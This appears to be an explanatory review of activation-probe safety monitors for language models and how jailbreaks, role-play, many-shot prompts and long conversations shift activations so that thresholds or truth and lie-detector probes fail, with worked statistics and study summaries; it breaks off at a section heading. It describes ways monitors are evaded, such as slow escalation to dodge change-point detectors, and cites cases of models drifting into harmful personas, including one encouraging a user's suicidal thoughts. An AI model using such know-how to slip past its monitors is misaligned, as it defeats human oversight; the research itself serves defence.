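# Detecting context-induced regime shifts in a language model's activations during deployment

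## What is a safety monitor on activations, and what is a regime shift?

A safety monitor is software that checks a language model's conversations during use and flags those that look harmful, deceptive or otherwise dangerous. Some monitors read the text of the conversation, while others read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes that text. Activation monitors need little extra computation because the model has already produced these numbers, and companies have begun to use them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse monitors in public versions of Gemini.

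Engineers set a monitor's alarm threshold using a certain kind of text, and the threshold suits text of that kind. A jailbreak or a long role-play may change the model's activations so much that a given score no longer means what it did when the engineers set the threshold. If the change lasts, it is a regime shift. Statisticians have had methods for detecting such changes in a stream of measurements since the 1950s, and researchers have recently started to apply them to language models.

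### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds its result to a running total that the next layer receives. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which presents a software library for running monitors on live models, calls this running total the standard place to read a model's internal state. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation holds 8,192 numbers, and a message of 100 tokens produces 100 activations at each layer.

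An activation depends on its token and on all the text before it. The word "key" has different activations in a question about locks and a question about music, and either activation changes if the question comes after forty turns of role-play. This dependence on context lets a monitor detect intent that no single word reveals, but it can also cause the monitor to make errors when the context changes.

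*FlowPrefill* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, describes two phases in which a model computes activations. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. It then generates its reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in before computing the next. A monitor that reads only the prompt, like the one Kramár and colleagues studied, can act before the reply begins but cannot check what the model then writes. A monitor that reads generated tokens can stop a reply partway through, though Khatri notes that in one widely used serving engine at least one more token will usually appear before the stop takes effect.

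Some recent monitors score the user's request and the model's reply separately. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one set of scores for the user's intent and another for the safety of the response, all updated at every token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a study from Reflection AI, uses different thresholds for requests and replies because harmless requests and harmless replies have different score distributions. Even a harmless conversation therefore contains a statistical change at the point where the user stops and the model starts.

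### From an activation to a score

A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score for some property, such as harmful intent. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose a toy model's activations hold three numbers instead of 8,192. If the activation is (0.4, −1.2, 2.0) and the weights are (1, 0.5, 1), the score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 2.0 = 1.8. Most probes then apply the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps the score to between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.86. To score a whole message, a probe may use the average over its tokens, the highest value, or an average that gives more weight to the most informative tokens.

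Engineers train the weights on labelled examples, adjusting them until examples with the property score high and the rest score low. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports such a direction for harmful intent in 12 models, and 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit it. But the direction found by reading the last token of a prompt was nearly at right angles to the one found by pooling all tokens by their maximum. A probe therefore finds a direction that separates two sets of examples under one way of reading them, which doesn't necessarily show where the model represents harm.

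*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-documented example, a probe meant to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short messages, some high-stakes (an alarmed complaint about negligence at a construction site) and some not (a squabble over where to have dinner). They trained probes on layer 31 activations from Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on six outside datasets that included medical reports, tool-use sessions and social media posts.

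Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5. McKenzie and colleagues measured more than 0.99 on held-out messages from their own synthetic data and a mean of about 0.92 on the outside datasets. The probe therefore misorders fewer than one in a hundred pairs on text like its training data and, on average, about one in twelve on text from elsewhere.

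Some of the causes are easy to see. The probe rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency", and stopped doing so when the researchers removed the word. Dangerous requests could get lower scores when they appeared in a mundane context, such as a travel itinerary. The proportion of messages with a given score that really were high-stakes also varied between datasets, and the probe mostly underestimated the stakes. These differences are between datasets, but a conversation that moves from one kind of text to another would presumably expose the probe to the same problem partway through.

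### Setting the threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, and choosing that threshold is called calibration. The usual method is to run the probe on a set of harmless messages and pick the score that only a small share of them exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold for a false-alarm budget α as the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores. With 200 harmless prompts and a budget of 5%, about ten prompts score above the threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

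The size of the calibration set limits the false-alarm rate an engineer can guarantee. If the threshold is the highest of m harmless scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. So Gao requires at least 59 independent harmless cases before certifying, with 95% confidence, that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5%. More importantly, the guarantee holds only if future harmless messages come from the same distribution as those cases.

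AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still miss many cases once a threshold is set. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best monitor that used a full language model to judge the text caught 55%. Gao tested an activation monitor on high-stakes inputs from the same project and got an AUROC of 0.945, but the monitor caught only half of the cases at a threshold certified for a 5% budget.

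The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per session. If a harmless task triggers ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Alfano and colleagues therefore calibrate on entire recorded sessions, where a single false flag can interrupt legitimate work.

### Three kinds of regime shift

Conversations vary in ways that no calibration set fully covers, and some users create the variation on purpose. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content it would otherwise refuse. In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character, whose views and rules may differ from the model's usual ones. A many-shot prompt fills a long context with examples of the behaviour the user wants the model to copy. In gradual escalation, the user starts with innocent or ambiguous requests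 and moves to openly malicious ones over several turns.

A regime is a persistent state in which the activations, or their relation to the monitored property, follow one stable distribution. A regime shift is a change from one regime to another, and the change point is the token or turn where it happens. The new pattern must last, so a single unusual token is not a regime shift.

A shift's effect on a monitor depends on which scores it changes. Suppose that, during calibration, harmless messages score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless messages and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens at the same threshold when the context changes.

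| Situation | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, harmful | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Off-axis shift | 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Score shift, up by 1 | 1 | 4 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Score shift, down by 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Meaning shift, classes merge | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Meaning shift, direction reverses | 3 | 0 | 75% | 1% | 0.02 |

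In an off-axis shift, the activations move at right angles to the probe's direction. For example, adding 10 to a number in the activation whose probe weight is zero moves the activation a long way but leaves the score unchanged. Something similar seems to happen when a conversation changes language. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on messages in one language, tested them in others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. A statistic computed on the whole activation might well raise an alarm here, and it would be correct that something had changed, but the safety monitor would still work as before.

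In a score shift, all the scores move together. The probe still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones just as well, so AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold is now wrong. Raising it from 2.33 to 3.33 would fully correct for the upward shift in the table. Even if the average score stayed the same, an increase in the standard deviation of the harmless scores from 1 to 1.5 would raise false alarms from 1% to 6% at the original threshold.

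Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured an unusually clean case, although its cause was a model update rather than a change of context. With the probe and threshold frozen, the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUROC in their main set of 18 comparisons moved by more than 0.0058. A change in the kind of text can have a similar effect. Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold to give 5% false alarms on curated prompts, but it gave 12% to 20% on prompts from real users, depending on the model. The false-alarm rate can also fall. A fixed threshold used by Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions but only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions.

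A meaning shift is worse because the direction the probe learned no longer tracks the property, so changing the threshold doesn't help. If the classes have merged, every threshold flags harmless and harmful messages at the same rate. If the direction has reversed, the monitor mostly flags harmless ones.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few inverted answers, false answers lay further along this direction than true ones. The direction might have tracked only which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers fitted a new one with opposite-day examples in the training data. The new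 direction still reversed during role-play conversations, including one in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The reversal affected questions about the subject of the conversation, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. An operator who tested the new direction mid-conversation with unrelated questions would probably have found nothing wrong.

Meaning shifts are also hard to detect from scores alone. In the last row of the table, the two classes have swapped scores. If harmful and harmless messages were equally common, this swap would leave the overall distribution of scores unchanged. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so the swap would produce many high scores, but without labels it would look just like an upward score shift.

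### A second statistic

A shift detector runs alongside the safety monitor and checks for a change in the stream of activations, or in the scores computed from them. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the task, for deployed models in general, as deciding whether "the system has entered a new regime". The detector computes a statistic W from everything observed so far and raises an alarm at the first time t when W exceeds a limit b. One classic choice of W is CUSUM, a running sum of evidence for a change. Raising b reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of tokens or turns between the change and the alarm.

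Xie would first build such detectors on visible prompts, responses and feedback, and treat internal activations as an optional refinement, because they differ between models and are often inaccessible. The main advantage of activations is timing. They are available at every token, whereas Xie scores an interaction after it is complete, when a harmful answer may already have reached the user. After an alarm, according to Xie, operators may have to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it for the new regime, which is a lot of wasted work if the alarm was false. The detector therefore has to detect a shift early enough for someone to act, with few enough false alarms that people keep taking them seriously. The central question is whether any statistic on activations can do both.

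## Does context change a model's internal state suddenly or gradually?

Sudden changes are easier to detect than gradual ones. If the activations jump at one turn and stay there, every later observation counts fully towards an alarm, and the detection delay can be measured from that turn. If they change gradually over forty turns, the early observations look almost normal and there may be no single change point to find. Researchers have reported both patterns. They disagree partly because they measured different things, since a steady change inside a model can produce an abrupt change in its behaviour.

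### How steady evidence gives an abrupt change

One account describes a model as having two modes, such as a safe mode and a harmful one, or its usual persona and a role-played one. Each mode has a probability, and the text in the prompt shifts probability from one to the other according to Bayes' rule. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply this account to models that read images as well as text. For a prompt that contains k harmful examples, their formula amounts to:

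log-odds of the harmful mode = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + kw

Here λ is the probability of the harmful mode before the model reads any examples, and w is the average evidence that one example adds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. The function σ, which most probes use to produce their final score, turns log-odds back into a probability.

The table works through an illustration with invented numbers. The log-odds start at −6, and each example adds 0.1.

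| Harmful examples | Log-odds | Probability of the harmful mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 20 | −4.0 | 2% |
| 38 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 60 | 0 | 50% |
| 82 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 98% |

The first 38 examples raise the probability by about 10 percentage points and the next 44 raise it by 80. Each example adds the same 0.1 to the log-odds, but someone who saw only the model's replies might conclude that something switched at around the 60th. How abrupt the change looks depends on w, the amount each example adds. If w were 1 instead of 0.1, the probability would go from 10% to 90% in four or five examples. Harmless examples lower the probability, so mixing them in slows the rise. If a quarter of the examples were harmless and each subtracted 0.1, the probability would reach 50% after 120 examples instead of 60.

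If a probe's raw score tracks the log-odds, it rises steadily from the first example, while the score after σ stays close to zero for a long time before it climbs. Monitoring the raw score could therefore reveal the drift before the model's behaviour changes much.

### Fitting the account to many-shot prompts

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this account on many-shot prompts. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations to push it towards some behaviour. Their formula is:

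log-odds = am + b + γN^(1 − α)

N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and b is the starting log-odds. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's answers. Because of the exponent, each example adds less to the log-odds than the one before, which makes the change more gradual. If α is 0.5 in the illustration above and γ is set to keep the 50% point at 60 examples, the probability reaches 10% at 24 examples and 90% at 112. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes 88 examples instead of 44.

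The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement, each answered as the persona would. The researchers then asked a new question and measured the probability of the persona's answer, using 25 prompt lengths, 33 steering strengths and 100 random prompts for each combination. On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour. The predicted number of examples needed to make the persona the more likely mode correlated at 0.97 with the measured number. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. However, the 70B model began to match the personas after only a few examples, so the same process may look like a jump in larger models.

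These excellent fits are to averages over 100 prompts. The average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve if every prompt switched the model abruptly, but at different points. A detector monitors one conversation at a time, and we can't tell from the averages whether the model's state changes gradually or suddenly within a single conversation.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded as they added harmful examples. Text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 21% of the time with no examples, 44% with four, 53% with eight and 62% with twelve. On the log-odds scale, the first four examples added about 1.0 and each later group of four added about 0.4. This looks more like the discounted evidence of Bigelow and colleagues than a constant w, and the results show no sign of a sudden jump. The success rate also rose steadily when Zhang and colleagues spread the examples over several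 turns.

They also looked for the two modes in Qwen3-VL-8B's activations. They collected activations under different prompts and fitted clustering models with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance between accuracy and simplicity. This result shows that the activations fall into two groups, but because they came from many different prompts, it doesn't show that any one conversation jumps from one group to the other.

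### How harmful examples move a request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the activations more directly. They put between 1 and 16 harmful question-and-answer pairs before a harmful request that the model refuses without them, and recorded the activation at the final token each time. They plotted these activations on a two-dimensional map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

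With one example, the request's activation was among those of the harmful prompts, as expected for a request the model refuses, and with 16 it had moved completely to the harmless side. The activations for two, four and eight examples fell in order between these endpoints. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The activation came to resemble that of a harmless request even though the wording of the request never changed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a probe to detect harmful intent.

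Chen and colleagues describe the movement as near-linear, but five positions on a two-dimensional map can't establish the shape of a curve. The number of examples doubled at each step, so even spacing on the map would mean that later examples moved the request less than earlier ones. The paper explains the drift by comparing the examples to small training steps, each pushing the activation in the direction that real training on harmful answers would. As written, its formula averages over the examples instead of adding them, so it explains the direction of the drift better than its growth.

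Another of their experiments suggests that an example's effect depends on its position in the prompt. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, 63.5% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then added one example of a refusal. The success rate fell to 58.0% when the refusal was at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it was in the middle, and 4.2% when it came after the final request. If the model kept a running total in which every example had a fixed weight, the position of the refusal wouldn't matter. Recent text seems to count for much more, and a single message can undo most of the effect of 32 examples.

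### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked activations over whole conversations. They first looked for a direction that separates a model's usual persona, the helpful assistant, from other characters. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 characters, ranging from an editor to a ghost. For each character, a model answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another language model judged whether each response was in character.

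For the characters that the model played convincingly, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the responses. This gave one vector per character. They did the same for responses in which the model behaved normally, and then took the difference:

Assistant Axis = average for normal behaviour − average for fully played characters

An activation's position along this axis is a single number, calculated like a linear probe's score. It is typically high for the normal assistant and low for other characters. The axis also lay close to the direction in which the characters differed most, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect how the researchers defined it.

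A language model then played the user in 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The conversations lasted up to 15 turns. In coding and writing, the average position drifted slightly but remained in the normal range. In therapy and philosophy, it slid to much lower values. The same pattern appeared in all three models and with each of three different models playing the user. The change could also be gradual within a single conversation. In one, Llama 3.3's position fell slowly as a distressed user became attached to it, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

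These slopes may come mostly from what the user says. Lu and colleagues tried to predict the position of each reply from the text of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, it would shift gradually when a conversation becomes more emotional turn by turn, and jump when a message suddenly changes the subject.

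One of their examples shows both a sudden and a gradual change. The user's first message told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and its activations were far from their normal position from the first reply. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought them back over several turns. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but by the end it refused one in half of the reruns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, also report both abrupt transitions when a role frames the conversation and a steady drift away from refusal.

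### Activation capping

To test whether position on the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues stopped it from falling too low. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at position 2 moves up by 3 to reach 5, while one at position 7 stays where it is. The researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 layers and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

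The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, the prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also prevented the harmful replies in the conversations the researchers replayed, including the one with the distressed user.

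This is good evidence that the axis plays a causal role, but a 60% reduction from those starting rates would still let roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks succeed. A detector that monitored only this axis would presumably miss some harmful shifts. It would also flag harmless ones, because playing an angel moves a model about as far from the assistant as playing a demon does.

The best-performing τ was close to the average position of normal assistant replies, so capping must alter many ordinary replies. That is acceptable for a correction that does almost no harm, but an alarm with the same threshold would constantly flag ordinary replies.

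### Longer conversations

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests that a conversation's history can have a lasting effect on a model, though the study measured responses, not activations. A simulated user kept up a harmful conversation with models that had refused at first. The share of safe responses fell over the first 11 turns and was lower still at turn 101, even though more of the user's messages became harmless. If only the current message mattered, the share of safe responses should have recovered.

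Other evidence suggests that coding may not keep a model stable. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took a real coding session with 9,643 steps, copied the context at 12 points, and asked an unrelated question at each one, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the assistant's usual manner. In 17 of 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 points compared with meaningless filler of the same length.

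The change had often appeared by the first snapshot, and it persisted even after the software condensed the older parts of the session. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change didn't depend on the details of one long history. This pattern fits the definition of a regime shift better than a slow drift would. But with only 12 snapshots in 9,643 steps, the change could have taken anywhere from one step to several hundred. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about something personal, while Lu and colleagues looked at replies to coding questions, so their results may be compatible.

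Change within the same conversation can look sudden or gradual depending on what is measured. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds. The stated opinions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed early, while the actions they chose in related tasks kept changing as the conversation got longer.

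Some conversations eventually settle into an attractor, a region that a system tends to move into and stay in, even from different starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. The debates began in similar places, but each model's debates gradually moved towards a different region. Repeating some of the debates with different random seeds led to similar regions, as did removing the instruction to take opposite sides. When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself, and some models moved much more than others.

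An attractor would give a detector a stable regime to recognise, although there may be no clear change point before the model reaches it. However, Ko and Geiping used a separate text model to measure the meaning of the replies, and the debating models' activations may not have changed in the same way.

### A sudden snap in 26 dialogues

The most direct claim of a sudden internal change comes from an informal experiment on Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 dialogues the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and in another 12 a user tried to get around its safety training. The experimenter recorded activations at all 80 layers every five turns from turn 5 to turn 30. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these the change looked like a sharp transition, most often at around turn 10. The experimenter had expected gradual drift.

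If this were right, it would be very encouraging for change-point detection, but the experiment provides very little evidence for it. With one recording every five turns, a gradual change over four turns could look the same as a sudden one. The experimenter also calculated the direction of failure from the difference between compliant and non-compliant activations in this small set of dialogues. With thousands of numbers in each activation, it's easy to find some direction that separates so few cases.

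The predictions are no more convincing. All 12 safety dialogues failed, so there were no successes to compare them with. In the 14 dialogues about contractions, activations at turn 5 predicted eventual failure with 71% accuracy, or 10 correct predictions. Guessing that all 14 would fail would have been right 9 times. The experimenter called the work exploratory, and it is best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment that records every token.

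### Which contexts give a change point?

The evidence for a sudden shift in the model's internal state is strongest when a single message imposes a new role or abruptly changes what the user is asking for. Most other contexts seem to shift the state gradually.

| Context | Most likely pattern | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A role imposed in one message | Change point at that message | Activations |
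| Many harmful examples in a prompt | Slope, which can look like a jump in behaviour | Activations and behaviour |
| Emotional or philosophical conversation | Slope over about 15 turns | Activations |
| Long adversarial conversation | Slope over as many as 100 turns | Behaviour |
| Long coding session | Early and lasting change, with uncertain timing | Behaviour |
| Two models in a long debate | Slope into a stable region | Text of the replies |

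Whether a change looks sudden or gradual also depends on how often the detector checks. A detector that checks once per turn might register a role-play instruction as a change point, but the instruction could be 200 tokens long, and the activations may shift gradually as the model processes it. None of these studies measured a change token by token.

An attacker who knows that a detector looks for jumps can try to make the change gradual by escalating slowly or mixing in harmless messages. When change is gradual, the people running the detector must decide how much is too much before they can say whether an alarm came late. A sensible threshold is the point where the safety monitor starts making more errors than its calibration allows, which might be well before or well after the model's behaviour changes.

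## When do monitors calibrated on other contexts stop working?

Researchers have found serious failures in safety monitors during role-play, very long prompts, multi-turn attacks and ordinary chat logs. In some cases a new threshold would fix much of the problem, but in others the score is no longer related to the property it was supposed to measure.

### A truth direction that reverses

Lampinen and colleagues found the starkest example in Gemma 3, a direction that separated true answers from false ones until a conversation reversed it. Such a reversal could easily be an artefact of how they read the activations, so their method deserves a close look.

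The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" right equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by preferring one word. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 each question with each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". This let them compare a true and a false answer to the same question, including answers the model wouldn't have chosen itself. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe followed by σ, to 90% of a set of generic questions and tested it on the rest.

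To measure how well the probe separated the answers, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score before σ, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its true answer and aᵢ⁻ is its false one. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the probe now scores the false answer higher. Adding 10 to every score would leave the margin unchanged, so a uniform shift alone can't make it negative.

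The "opposite day" prompt contained three exchanges. The margin fell substantially after the first, which only announced the game, and was negative after the next two, which gave inverted answers. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy on generic questions falling from 99% to 12%, so the researchers refitted the direction with opposite-day examples before continuing.

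They tested the new direction on two main conversations: a published discussion with another model about whether it was conscious, and a role-play about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. The researchers replayed both scripts as though Gemma had written the model's side, and asked their test questions at different points.

In both conversations the margin became negative only for questions about the topic, and Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

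| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

A truth monitor built on this direction would therefore tend to approve false answers at just the point when the model started giving them.

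The reversal appeared again when Gemma wrote its own replies to the questions about consciousness, so replaying somebody else's script didn't cause it. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth with each speaker. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely moved. A story about a language model that became conscious had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations, so the model's part in the conversation seems to matter more than the topic.

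A regime in which the monitor is wrong can evidently end within a single message. The researchers added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asked the model to review its earlier replies and the model criticised them. This partly undid the reversal. The margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back towards zero, although the margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell.

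Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and asking a test question may change the role the model is playing. Among the smaller Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter one showed a weaker reversal and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. If the effect grows with model size, as the researchers suspect, tests on small models will underestimate it in larger ones.

### Lie detectors in role-play

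In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked whether earlier probes had the same weakness. They tested eight linear probes for truth, lies or deception, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

The researchers wrote system prompts, standing instructions placed before a conversation, for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. These included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each model answered questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as the usual assistant and once as the persona. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely as the persona, which left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses. The responses are on-policy, meaning the model under test wrote them.

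Most probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But in that setup, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false answers as more truthful than true ones.

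| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict supplied facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
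| The researchers' new training data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The compliance test is one of three that the researchers built to find out what the probes had really learned. Each separates truth from something that usually accompanies it:

- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.
- **Likelihood.** A scoring rule rewards wrong answers over many rounds, until the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
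- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree with her or not.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. On Llama, all but one scored below chance for compliance, and the exception ranked answers backwards in other tests. Models normally comply with instructions when they tell the truth, so a probe can learn to detect compliance and still appear to detect lies very well. A persona prompt separates compliance from truthfulness, because the persona's false answer is now the compliant one.

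This gives a second explanation for meaning shifts. The model's representation of truth may have stayed the same, and the probe may have tracked something else from the beginning, with the mistake becoming visible only in the new context. Scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but they call for different remedies, since better training data could fix a probe that learned the wrong thing.

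Results from the new probe support this. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added questions with system prompts that required the wrong answer. For example, they might instruct the model always to answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as honest even though it disobeyed the instruction. They also read the activation at the marker that ends the reply, rather than at the last word. For the simplest earlier probe, this change raised the AUROC with separate prompts from 0.63 to 0.90. Adding the contradictory instructions accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

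The new probe's AUROC, averaged over the 15 personas, never fell below 0.90 on any of the three models. It was lower for some individual personas, such as 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the persona prompt. There are probably other misleading cues too, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.17 with a shared persona prompt. The study reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether any fixed threshold would have kept the same false-alarm rate.

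The training recipe closely resembles the opposite-day examples that failed to stop the reversal in Gemma 3. One difference is that von Klinski and colleagues used single questions, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used whole conversations in which the model had argued for the false claims. Running the new probe on those conversations would be very useful.

### Does role-play change what the model represents as true?

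In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less change. They gave Llama 3.3 70B prompts for 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and used a truth probe to score false statements that were widely believed in the persona's time, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. For comparison, they scored other false statements on the same topics, which the persona would have rejected.

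The model gave the persona's identity in every test, so the prompts worked. But the persona's false beliefs scored only slightly higher than the matched falsehoods and well below the true statements. The model's behaviour was consistent with this after it was fine-tuned (trained further) on answers written in character. When a user challenged its statements, it defended the persona's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true both then and now.

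These results seem to contradict the reversals in Gemma 3, but differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message, while the Gemma experiments scored an answer that appeared to come from the model. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the Sturgeon results didn't change significantly when they moved the statements to the model's side of the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues also preceded the test with a persona prompt or up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life, neither of which argued for the claims they tested. In Gemma, the reversals occurred only for questions about the topic of the conversation. Role-play may therefore leave most of a probe's readings intact and corrupt those on topics discussed in the role.

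### Is a false statement in a role a lie?

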